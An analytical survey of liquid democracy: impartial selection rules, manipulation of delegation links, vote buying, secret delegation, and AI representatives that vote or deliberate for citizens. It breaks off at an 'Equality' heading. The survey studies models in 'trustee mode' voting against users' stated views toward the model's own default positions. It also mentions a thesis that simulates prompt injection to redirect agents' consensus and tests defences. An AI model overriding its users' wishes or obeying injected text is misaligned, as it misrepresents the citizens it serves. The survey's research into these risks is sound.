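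In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) study how much support an impartial rule has to give up. They take the highest number of incoming links that any group of the required size has and divide it by the number that the selected group has. This approximation ratio is 1 for a perfect rule and 4 for a rule that gets only a quarter of the possible links. They prove that an impartial rule that doesn't use chance and always fills a fixed number of seats can't guarantee any finite ratio unless everyone gets a seat.

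An example with three people and two seats shows how the proof works. When there are no links, the rule has to leave someone out, say Cara. Now take the four networks in which Cara links to nobody and Ana and Ben each link either to Cara or to nobody. In three of them Cara is the only person with support, so a rule with a finite ratio must give her a seat. Ana's seat can't depend on her own link, so the networks in which she has a seat come in pairs that differ only in that link, and she gets a seat an even number of times. The same is true of Ben. Adding Cara's three seats makes the total odd, but two seats in each of four networks make eight, so no such rule can exist.

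Holzman and Moulin study the case where everyone must nominate exactly one other person and only one person wins. Here too, no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person nominated by everyone else wins. One of their rules divides people into districts. A person nominated by more than half of their own district becomes a local winner, and the local winner with the most nominations from people who are not local winners wins overall. If there is no local winner, a default person chosen in advance wins, even if nobody nominated them, which would be hard to justify for a public office.

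They also prove that an impartial rule can't work with anonymous nominations. Whoever counts the nominations has to know who made each one, so impartiality conflicts with a fully secret ballot.

### Splitting the group at random

Chance makes much better rules possible. Alon and colleagues propose this one:

1. Assign everyone at random to one of several groups.
2. Ignore all links between people in the same group.
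3. Fill a roughly equal share of the seats from each group, choosing the people with the most links from the other groups.

People's links can't influence who is chosen from their own group, so they gain nothing by withholding one. With two groups the ratio is at most 4. On average the split discards half of the links, those between people in the same group. It can also put most of the best-supported people into one group that doesn't have enough seats for them, which loses up to half of the remaining links.

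Larger bodies can use more groups and lose fewer links. Alon and colleagues suggest setting the number of groups at about the cube root of the number of seats, and prove that the ratio then approaches 1 as the number of seats grows. A parliament of 535 would need nine groups and would keep about eight links in nine, so an impartial method need not lose much support.

Impartial rules do worse when they can choose only one winner. Alon and colleagues prove that no such rule can have a ratio below 2, and Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a rule that reaches this limit. It goes through people one by one in a random order. Each new person takes the lead if they have more support from people earlier in the order, not counting the current leader's link to them, and whoever leads at the end wins.

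Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) report in *Impartial Selection with Predictions* that if everyone nominates exactly one person, the best rule known gets about 67% of the maximum support on average, and no rule can guarantee more than 75%. They also show that a forecast of the winner can help. In this setting, one of their rules always picks the most nominated person if the forecast is right, and still gets at least half of the maximum on average if it is wrong. But in public life, people would also fight over who makes the forecast.

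### Deals between candidates

Impartial rules assume that people act alone and care only about winning. Alon and colleagues prove that if even two people can work together, no rule can guarantee much more than picking people at random. Their proof uses a network where two people link to each other and nobody else has any links. At least one of the two must gain nothing from these links, or the pair could benefit by faking them. If that person's own link is removed, they have all the support in the network but still no better chance than in a near-random draw.

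A real network has millions of links, so a deal between two people would usually matter much less than in this extreme case. Such a deal can still do damage in a small group. In a pilot at the US National Science Foundation, applicants for research grants reviewed each other's proposals. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an analysis in which Naghizadeh and Liu argue that two colluding applicants could do significant harm there.

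People may also want their friends to win. The business owners in Amravati favoured relatives and close friends when a prize depended on their rankings. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies a group whose members all know who deserves a grant, but the organiser doesn't. Each member most wants to win, would next prefer a friend to win, and least wants an enemy to win.

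If the organiser knows who is neutral towards whom, a rule can ignore reports from anyone who isn't neutral. This works whenever every two members have at least one neutral person in common. Without that knowledge, no rule can both make honesty the best choice for everyone and always pick someone who deserves the grant. A trust network records some friendships, but people who expect the software to discount their friends' support have a reason to hide those friendships.

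### Changing other people's links

An attacker can also change other people's links, by breaking into their accounts or persuading them to switch. Changing one link can move more votes than changing one ballot, because a link can carry votes delegated by many people. Suppose a motion is losing by 520 votes to 480, and Ana has passed 21 votes, including her own, to someone who opposes it. Redirecting Ana's link to a supporter moves all 21 votes, and the motion passes by 501 to 499. Under direct voting, the attacker would have to change 21 ballots.

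*Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) studies an outsider who wants one candidate to win and can redirect only a limited number of delegation links. Voters can approve of several candidates, and people who delegate to several others approve of everyone their delegates approve of. In an example with six voters, the leading candidate has five approvals and the outsider's favourite has four, but redirecting one link reverses those numbers.

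The table shows how hard it is to find the cheapest set of changes that makes the favourite win.

| | Each ballot approves one candidate | Ballots can approve several |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate per person | Quick to compute | NP-hard, even with at most three approvals |
| Several delegates per person | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Whether the problem is hard with one delegate per person and at most two approvals is still open.

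These results offer little protection. NP-hardness concerns the worst case and the plan that takes the least effort, while an attacker needs only a plan they can carry out. A yes-or-no vote with one delegate per person falls into the easy case, and many national questions take this form. When each person has one delegate and only a few people cast votes themselves, a method by Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues finds the least-effort plan in reasonable time. Attacks are therefore easier to plan, as well as more rewarding, when votes are concentrated on a few delegates.

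An attacker could instead change who takes part. In *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy*, Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues (2025) consider outsiders who alter an election, for instance by adding or removing voters, to increase one delegate's voting weight. The problems are again easy when each person accepts at most one delegate and mostly hard when people accept several. They also note that organisers who are allowed to leave out a few voters can in effect choose which ones.

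A better defence is to let people see the changes. Software could notify citizens whenever their own link changes or their vote ends up with someone new, and it could publish all links so that anyone can recount the result. But publishing the links also helps people who want to buy votes or pressure voters.

### Buying votes and taking over

Votes are openly for sale in some blockchain organisations. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examines four of them and finds that the three or four largest token holders could decide almost every vote on their own. An outsider would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tokens to change the result for most proposals, assuming that existing voters didn't react.

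Borrowing votes can be far cheaper than buying tokens. *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, by Zhuolun Li and Evangelos Pournaras, describes markets where people can buy delegated voting power for a single proposal on Arbitrum, a blockchain network. It cites a report from the news site CryptoSlate about a user who spent $10,000 to control votes backed by $6.5 million in tokens, or about 0.15% of the tokens' value. High token prices therefore give little protection if owners will lend out their votes for a small fee.

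Outsiders can also take over a whole system. Steem is a blockchain for social media whose users elect "witnesses" to run it. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that its 21 witness seats rarely changed hands and that a few large holders might control them. Li and Pournaras, citing a CoinDesk report from March 2020, write that a hostile takeover then removed the top-ranked witnesses together.

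Steem had a safeguard against people buying tokens, voting and quickly selling them again, but it didn't prevent the takeover. Users have to lock up tokens to gain a stake, and *SteemOps* (2021) explains that they can withdraw them only in thirteen weekly instalments. They therefore risk a fall in the price before they can sell.

A country that gives each citizen one vote has no tokens to sell, but its popular delegates would still be targets, because one person who holds 100,000 votes is easier to bribe or threaten than 100,000 people. Li and Pournaras cite the US Electoral College in 2016, whose members received death threats and faced organised pressure to change their votes.

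### Hiding delegations until the count

Their remedy is to keep delegations secret while people are making them. This is meant to stop voters from following the crowd and to leave buyers without proof of what they paid for. The system works as follows:

1. Organisers publish a list of eligible accounts. Each voter names delegates in order of preference and can add a fallback ballot of their own. People who want to vote directly submit only a ballot.
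2. Software encrypts the submission and posts it on a public record that nobody can alter. All submissions have the same length, so their size doesn't show who delegated.
3. The software splits each decryption key among the members of a committee. A set number of members have to combine their parts to open a submission, which they do only after voting closes.
4. Each vote goes to the voter's first delegate who took part. If none of the delegates did, the fallback ballot counts. If delegations form a loop, software moves one person in it to their next choice.
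5. Anyone can then repeat the count from the public record.

Voters may submit as often as they like, and only the last submission counts. A voter under threat can submit what the coercer demands, hand over proof, and replace it later. Li and Pournaras prove that, until the count, the coercer can't tell whether the later submission changed anything, as long as the encryption holds and there aren't enough corrupt committee members to open submissions early.

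A coercer can get around this protection by forbidding a second submission and checking the public record to see whether one appears. Li and Pournaras suggest that every voter's software should resubmit on a fixed schedule, so that extra submissions don't show that a voter disobeyed. That doesn't help against a coercer who watches what a voter submits just before the deadline, forbids the voter to take part at all, or steals the voter's login.

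### How many votes the design saves

No large system uses this design, so Li and Pournaras simulated delegations using real ballots. Their main data come from a vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland, where 1,700 people cast valid ballots and 222 of them also answered surveys. They also used 20 similar votes from Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, with 6,000 to 96,000 voters each, and a survey of 60,000 US adults.

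The simulations treat the less expert half of the voters as absent and let them delegate to the most expert tenth. In Aarau, where the surveys allowed it, people were more likely to choose delegates of similar age and politics from their own district. When delegations are visible, voters are also more likely to choose popular delegates. The parameter *h* sets the strength of this effect, as γ does in the model of Gölz and colleagues.

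The main test removes the 30% of delegates with the most delegations, as if they had been attacked or had failed to vote. On average, the 20 city votes lose 26.4% of ballots with one delegate per person, but 3.0% with ranked delegates and a fallback ballot. The next table compares hidden delegations with visible ones under strong herding (*h* = 1.5), using Aarau and smaller samples from five of the city votes.

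| Ballots lost | Aarau, hidden | Aarau, visible | Five city votes, hidden | Five city votes, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 30.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% | 48.9% |
| Ranked delegates | 20.7% | 41.5% | 16.8% | 43.2% |
| Ranked delegates and fallback | about 3% | about 3% | about 3% | about 3% |

The paper gives the worst case as 49%, which is right for the city votes but slightly too low for Aarau.

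The 3% would be the same for any electorate, because delegates make up a tenth of the voters, and if 30% of them fail, 3% of all ballots are missing. Everyone else's vote counts because the simulation assumes that everyone who delegates also fills in a fallback ballot. If only half of those who delegate do so, the 20 city votes lose about 10%. People who delegate to save time are unlikely to study the question and fill in a ballot as well, so the real loss could be much higher than 3%.

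The table also shows that the fallback ballot saves just as many votes when delegations are visible. Secrecy helps when fallback ballots are missing, because it keeps votes from concentrating on a few delegates. In Aarau, the most popular delegate attracts 14% of first choices when delegations are hidden and 64% when they are visible and herding is strong. In a separate simulation where 150 people can pass votes along chains, one person ends up with almost all the power when delegations are visible, compared with a largest share of about 24% when they are hidden.

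How much secrecy would help in practice depends on *h*, which nobody has measured for delegations. Studies of other online networks suggest values between 0 and 1.5. The simulations set *h* to 0 whenever delegations are hidden, although famous people would still be well known and could campaign for votes.

### Whether delegates represent their followers

Saving votes doesn't guarantee that the result reflects what people want. Li and Pournaras measure accuracy as the share of project pairs that the result ranks in the same order as a vote by everyone would. In Aarau, with every absent person delegating and no delegates failing, accuracy depends on what the delegates submit:

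| What counts for the absent half | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 |
| The delegate's own ballot | 0.825 |
| The median of the group's ballots | 0.850 |
| Projects chosen by a vote within the group | 0.862 |
| The average of the group's ballots | 0.908 |

Delegates' own ballots don't make up for the missing votes, because the absent half is younger on average and likes projects such as a free clothes exchange, which the older delegates give few points.

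In the other data, delegates' own ballots usually made little difference to accuracy. The typical change in the city votes was zero, though accuracy fell by 14% in one vote. In the US survey it fell by 3%, or one policy question out of 34. The median ballot did badly in the city votes, where accuracy typically fell by 5%, and by 23% in the worst case, because few projects had majority support within a group.

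The average ballot did best in Aarau, but delegates couldn't use it in the proposed system, which hides their followers from them until voting closes. Delegates would also need to know how each follower wanted to vote, and a system with this information could count the followers' votes directly.

When delegates vote for what they want, accuracy is 0.831 if none of them fail. It rises to 0.882 when the most popular 30% of delegates fail and fallback ballots take over, because more people's own opinions count.

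### The price of an open count

After the count, everybody can see every delegation and ballot next to the account that submitted it. The accounts are pseudonymous, but a buyer or coercer who knows a voter's account can wait for the count and then pay or punish the voter. The system therefore stops only buyers and coercers who need proof before voting ends, and it does not provide the lasting secrecy that citizens expect from a national ballot.

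The published network also shows the most popular delegates, so herding and targeted pressure can resume before the next vote. Li and Pournaras mention an earlier design by Link and colleagues that hides delegations permanently by having voters pass anonymous credentials to their delegates in private. That design avoids this problem, but nobody can check afterwards whether the votes went to the delegates citizens chose.

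## When software delegates or votes for the citizen

In the systems described so far, every vote ultimately reaches a person who answers the question. Software can take over more of the process, including answering the question. The table shows four degrees of automation.

| Degree of automation | What the citizen decides | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Standing delegate | Who votes by default, and when to vote in person | Applies the default |
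| Vote passed along trust links | Whom to trust in general | Works out who casts the vote on each question |
| Delegate recommended or picked by an algorithm | Whether to accept a suggestion, or whom the algorithm may pick from | Compares people and names one |
| AI representative | What to tell the software, and whether to correct it | States an opinion or casts the vote |

Even a standing default requires people to make a choice, and most don't. Some large fund managers let small investors pick a ready-made voting policy for the shares they hold through a fund. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report that only 2% of eligible investors did so in a Vanguard pilot. Dynamically distributed democracy requires less of citizens because it passes votes along existing links, and the rule of Hernández and colleagues picks the best match from the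 people a citizen trusts.

In all of these systems, the chain of delegation ends with a person who has an opinion and can be asked to defend it. An AI representative is software, usually built on a language model, that states views or votes on behalf of a particular person. It can cast a vote without anyone having thought about the question. Much depends on whether the software waits for the citizen's approval or acts alone.

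### How researchers build and test them

Developers can describe the person in the model's instructions, using a few demographic facts, a set of survey answers or a long interview. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means retraining part of it on examples of people's choices. Researchers often call the result a digital twin. To test it, they hold back some real choices and count how many the twin predicts correctly.

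Augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would use such twins to give citizens a say on individual policies instead of whole party programmes. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tests the idea with data from 267 volunteers in Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, the volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Large language models learned from the choices of half the volunteers and predicted those of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

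A tougher benchmark assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict. All the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. This part of the work dates from 2024, so the models are old.

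The twins were also less personal than the name suggests. The models received each test volunteer's demographic details and political leaning but none of their choices, so two people with the same profile would get the same twin.

That can be enough to estimate what a group wants. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for more people raised this to about 75%. Such an improvement is useful for polling, but it is a weak basis for casting a particular person's vote.

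Richer information might make a twin more personal. In 2024, Park and colleagues gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on a survey. This score is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again, a twin with that score predicts 68% of their answers correctly.

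*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins given rich personal information were only modestly more accurate than the same model without it, and that their answers had an average correlation of just 0.20 with the real person's. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they model.

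A model's predictions can be highly accurate but correlate weakly with people's actual answers. If 80% of people support a policy, a model that answers "yes" for everybody is right 80% of the time, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another. It is wrong about everyone who disagrees with the majority, and these are the people for whom a personal representative would matter most.

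### For whom the predictions fail

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for errors that don't show up in an average. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, predict how people voted in US presidential elections. The data came from surveys of 3,793 voters in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020. Each profile included race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics.

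For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly and came within about 3 percentage points of the overall result. Their estimates for large groups were much less accurate. The table shows by how many points the models underestimated each group's Democratic share.

| Group and model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Claude | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Men, Llama | 12.0 | 13.7 | 2.7 |
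| High school or less, Claude | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| High school or less, Llama | 11.0 | 16.2 | 6.3 |

Claude also overestimated women's Democratic share, by 3.5 points in 2020, so its predicted gender gap was about three times the real one. The errors for men and women partly cancelled, leaving the total 3.1 points off. An error of that size could still reverse many elections, because moving 3.1% of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 6.2 points.

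Among racial groups, the largest error in 2020 was for Native American voters. Both models overestimated their Democratic share by almost 14 points, though the survey included only 89 of them. For Black voters, both models were within 1 point.

Asking Claude several times and taking the majority answer doesn't make it more accurate, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Leaving gender out of the voter profiles cut Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%. But when Qi and colleagues left out race, Claude underestimated the Democratic share of Black voters by 18.5 points.

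Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its error for Native American voters in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points. A designer therefore has no simple rule for choosing which facts to include, and has to check the results against real votes, which don't exist for a new policy question.

### Standing in for people who abstain

Some proposals would use AI representatives only for citizens who abstain. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested this with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 voting scenarios, drawn from US presidential elections and the Aarau vote on local projects.

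The models' agreement with individuals depended heavily on the ballot. With two presidential candidates, they matched people's choices 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, agreement averaged 28% for a survey held before the vote and 6% for the vote itself.

The 84.5% comes from the same series of US election surveys that Qi and colleagues used, and mostly from older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same, and slightly below the small Llama model on the 2020 data. The limit is therefore probably the information in the profiles, since a more capable model can't recover reasons for voting that the profiles leave out.

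In Aarau, the AI and human votes matched much more closely in group results than in individual ballots. Under two proportional counting rules, one of them the Method of Equal Shares, the AI and human outcomes agreed by about 70% on average. Some of this agreement comes from the counting rule, because Equal Shares lets cheap projects win with little support, so many of the same projects win whoever votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that 84% of the winners stayed the same when 80% of voters were missing and no AI replaced them.

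One study of abstention used surveys to find voters with little political engagement, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. It removed their ballots and had AI representatives vote instead. Among 252 voters, 126 counted as having low engagement. Replacing 94 of them recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters did.

But all of these "abstainers" had voted, since otherwise there would have been no ballots to compare. The models were also given the voters' survey answers about what kinds of project they favoured. Leaving out those answers reduced agreement by 18%, more than leaving out any other information. People who really abstain are unlikely to fill in such a survey first.

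The language models' choices were also less consistent than people's when the ballot format changed (71% to 76%, compared with 97%). An ordinary machine-learning model predicted individual choices slightly better than the language models did.

Majumdar and colleagues intend AI representation for citizens who want to take part but face obstacles, not for people who abstain on purpose. They would like it to help the citizens it represents participate again, so that it is no longer needed. A system would need to tell the two groups apart. It could ask people to sign up, but the Vanguard pilot suggests few would.

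### Habermolt

An AI representative can also take part in the discussion before a vote. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views, which it draws on in every debate.
2. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. The user doesn't have to be present or even know about the debate.
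3. The agent writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks a list of statements that the group might agree on. It can add a statement of its own.
4. Software picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins.
5. A weekly email shows the user one recent action that may have misrepresented them. The user can edit or withdraw anything, and the software then recalculates the result.

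If someone proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents review it. The current winner can therefore depend partly on rankings that neither users nor their agents made.

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates, about 15 per agent. People chose to join, so the users are not a sample of any population.

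The main problem was that the opinions agents wrote on their own were too alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each debate on a scale where 1 means that two texts are practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic.

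Only 33 opinions followed such an interview, so the comparison is rough. But agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on other software, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar. The most likely explanation is that agents gave the model's usual answer when they lacked information. Similarity alone can't show how many users would have rejected what their agent wrote.

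Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, but many probably never looked at them. Correcting the notes also affects only future debates. The user still has to find and change each past opinion based on the same mistake, which takes more work if the agent has been more active.

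The winning statements tended to be vague. Two language models judged how ready the statements were to put into practice and gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. Statements from a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

The judges disagreed about whether those specific statements represented the participants. One judge preferred the specific statements to a standard summary for 26% of agents, and the other did for 87%. The scores are therefore weak evidence about representation, and no users took part in the judging.

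Low and colleagues warn that agents like these could distort decisions while making participation look broad. Fifty-four opinions look like a lively debate even if two thirds of them open with the same words.

### Copying views or serving interests

Even an agent that knows its user's views perfectly needs a rule for what to do when those views seem mistaken. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Others think representatives should do what their voters want.

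*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in software. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 100 fictional voter profiles, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on these voters' behalf. In copying mode ("delegate" in the paper), the model predicts how the person would vote now. In trustee mode, it estimates how each outcome would affect them.

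In one version of trustee mode, the model scores "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 for their short-term and long-term effects on the voter. If β is the weight on the short term, the total for "yes" is

$$U_{\text{yes}}=\beta\,u_{\text{short, yes}}+(1-\beta)\,u_{\text{long, yes}}$$

The total for "no" is calculated the same way, and the higher total decides the vote. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. With β at 0.9, "no" wins 59 to 44. With β at 0.1, "yes" wins 76 to 51. The result changes at β = 0.6, so in this example whoever sets β decides the vote.

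Fulay and colleagues also prompted each model for a position without giving it a profile. On contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, these default positions leaned liberal. The table shows how often votes on contested subjects matched the model's default, averaged over the four models. In this comparison, trustee mode gave most weight to the long term.

| Voter profile | Copying mode | Trustee mode |
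|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democrat | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% of profiles. The biggest changes were among Republicans and people on low incomes, whose predicted views differed most from the model's estimate of their long-term interest.

The argument for trustee mode rests on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these subjects, the votes of Republican profiles matched the experts 87% of the time in trustee mode, compared with 68% in copying mode. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias.

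However, the experiment can't distinguish the benefit from the bias. The models' default positions agreed with the experts on all five subjects, so a model that only pushed votes towards its own position would have produced the same improvement. A better test would use questions on which the model's default position is known to be wrong. And because the voters are fictional, nobody can ask them what they want or find out what would have served their interests.

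Defenders of trustee mode can point out that human trustees also act on their own views, and that a citizen could choose the mode knowingly. Fulay and colleagues want any such deference to be explicit. But everyone who uses the same model gets the same default, whereas human trustees differ from one another.

### A million votes from one model

Suppose a million people use AI representatives, and 510,000 of them favour a proposal. In both cases below, the representatives correctly predict their users' wishes about 85% of the time.

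| Errors | Supporters recorded as "yes" | Opponents recorded as "yes" | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 15% on each side | 433,500 | 73,500 | 507,000 |
| Shared lean towards "no": 20% of supporters, 10% of opponents | 408,000 | 49,000 | 457,000 |

Independent errors nearly cancel, and the proposal still passes. A shared lean defeats it, although the representatives are just as accurate on average.

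A similar problem arises when a question has a correct answer. Suppose each representative is right 60% of the time. A certain share of them all give the model's common answer, and the others answer independently, based on what their users told them.

| Share giving the common answer | Correct votes if it is right | Correct votes if it is wrong | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | Almost always |
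| 10% | 64% | 54% | Almost always |
| 20% | 68% | 48% | 60% of the time |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% of the time |

Once more than a sixth of the representatives give the common answer, the majority is right only when the model is right. The model's answer alone then determines the result, as the centre's does in the star, even though every citizen has a separate representative with one vote.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly the errors of real models are related. They set up small betting markets in which copies of a model bet on the answers to factual questions. If the errors of *N* forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

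$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million would also be worth only 1.4, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%.

The formula can make majority votes look more accurate than they are. When 20% of representatives give a common answer, the correlation between any two is only about 0.04, so the formula gives 25 independent voters. At 60% accuracy each, a majority of 25 independent voters would be right about 85% of the time, but the majority in this example is right only 60% of the time.

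Using several models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between different small models, which raises the limit from the equivalent of 1.4 independent forecasters to 2.5. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed more than 350 models and, according to Begin and colleagues, found that correlated errors are widespread and grow with capability.

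*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on how much agreement one considers normal. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will often agree, even if neither influences the other. This is a good reason to be careful about blaming a common origin, but shared errors damage a vote whatever their cause.

The more useful comparison is with people, who also make mistakes together, as in Gilbert and colleagues' examples of misleading news. A shared model adds an influence on every question. It remains unknown how much worse this is than ordinary human agreement, because models have been measured on factual questions and forecasts, not votes.

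*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable agent could collect delegations from many users in blockchain organisations. A cap on voting weight would limit that agent's influence, but not the combined influence of a million agents that run on the same model and hold one vote each.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* recommends ranked delegates and a fallback ballot for both machine and human delegates. These help when a model is offline, but a biased model still votes and so doesn't trigger the fallback. A system would at least have to record which model each representative runs on, similar to the disclosure Begin and colleagues suggest for prediction markets.

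### Steering, monitoring and lost skills

Whoever runs the system has more influence than any delegate. The operator chooses the model and writes its instructions and the interview questions. One update could change how a million representatives vote, even if no citizen has changed their mind or moved a trust link.

Gudiño-Rosero replies that capture is less likely because there are many suppliers and citizens can switch between them. Competition helps against an operator who cheats openly, but less against a bias that citizens can't see or that competing models share.

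Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that changes the behaviour of a model that reads it. An agent that reads other participants' opinions is exposed to this attack in every debate. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom to simulate attacks designed to amplify some views or redirect the consensus. The thesis also tests defences, including software that detects injections and training that makes models more resistant.

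A representative also needs to know a lot about its user. In their work on shareholders, Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time people spend teaching their representative and how faithfully it votes. This teaching produces a detailed file on the user's political views, which an employer, a party or a government might want to read. Majumdar and colleagues leave open how to protect voters' privacy and who should choose the training data.

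Habermolt lets users run their own agent elsewhere, which keeps the notes off the platform, but few citizens would manage this. Gudiño-Rosero also builds twins of Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records. This avoids monitoring citizens because it uses politicians' votes and speeches, which are already public.

People may also lose the habit of thinking about politics. Fulay and colleagues concede that shareholders who rely on AI representatives could become less engaged and, in time, less able to understand the decisions. Delegating to a person carries the same risk, but the citizen still has to judge that person. Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds, but in Habermolt people are mostly absent while their agents debate. Low and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether reading the results changes what users think.

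Supporters reply that without such software, citizens more often don't vote at all, or have a fund manager vote for them without knowing what they want, than cast a well-informed vote on everything. Fulay and colleagues argue that a software representative could give such people a voice, as long as they can inspect and control it. This is a good argument for offering representatives to people who ask for them, but not for assigning one to everybody who doesn't vote. The low number of corrections in Habermolt also shows that people may not use their right to control the software.

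Official bodies have been cautious. *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), an August notice about a policy brief by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on joint work with the OECD covering 50 cases in 22 countries. It lists nine uses of AI, including simulation, but the most common are analysing citizens' comments, translation and virtual assistants such as chatbots. The foundation holds that AI should help governments listen without replacing democratic judgement. The Spanish journalist David Bollero goes further in *Que la IA no vote por ti* (2026), arguing that voting belongs to the citizen and should not be transferable to AI.

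No AI representative cast a binding public vote in the experiments described here. Fulay and colleagues propose company votes as a first real test. Shareholders could vote on some proposals themselves, which would show how often their AI representatives would have voted differently, and a mistake would do much less harm than in a national decision.

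## Whether the result is legitimate for a whole nation

A law binds even people who voted against it or didn't vote. A way of making laws is legitimate if these people have good reason to accept its results, even ones they think are wrong. Shareholders who dislike a company's decisions can sell their shares, but citizens can't easily leave their country, so a state has to meet a higher standard.

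Christian Blum and Christina Isabel Zuber's 2016 article *Liquid Democracy: Potentials, Problems, and Perspectives* makes a leading philosophical case for liquid democracy. According to Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer's *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy* (2022), Blum and Zuber's version lets citizens delegate on a single issue, a policy area or everything.

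Blum and Zuber defend this system because it moves votes towards people who know more and treats citizens more equally. Both arguments depend on citizens choosing their own delegates, so they give little support to systems in which software infers the links.

### Consent

Nobody could approve every use of their vote in advance. *Liquid Representation* (Voorbergen, 2024) reports that the Dutch parliament voted on 4,545 motions in 2019, almost 90 a week. Citizens must therefore give any representative some general authority, and elections ask them to give a very broad one. In Voorbergen's example, someone who wants a Christian environmentalist has to settle for an atheist one because no closer match is standing. Delegating votes by subject lets citizens choose representatives who match their views more closely.

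Grossi and Nitsche describe a default delegation as a citizen's answer to the question of who, if anyone, should act for them when they don't act themselves. The answer also covers issues that nobody has raised yet. This is a good defence of standing delegations, but not of links that software infers from online contact, because nobody asked those citizens the question.

General trust links are a borderline case. They could count as authority if the form made clear that the trusted person, or someone further along the chain, might cast the citizen's vote. Letting someone further along the chain cast it is a lot to agree to. Voorbergen notes that in ordinary proxy voting, the proxy can't pass the vote to someone else without the voter's consent.

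Passing on the votes of everyone who doesn't vote also stops people from abstaining on purpose. Citizens would need a way to say that nobody may use their vote. The people who receive votes should have a choice too, and Voorbergen sees a case for asking them first. Otherwise software could give thousands of votes to someone who expected to cast only one.

### Equality

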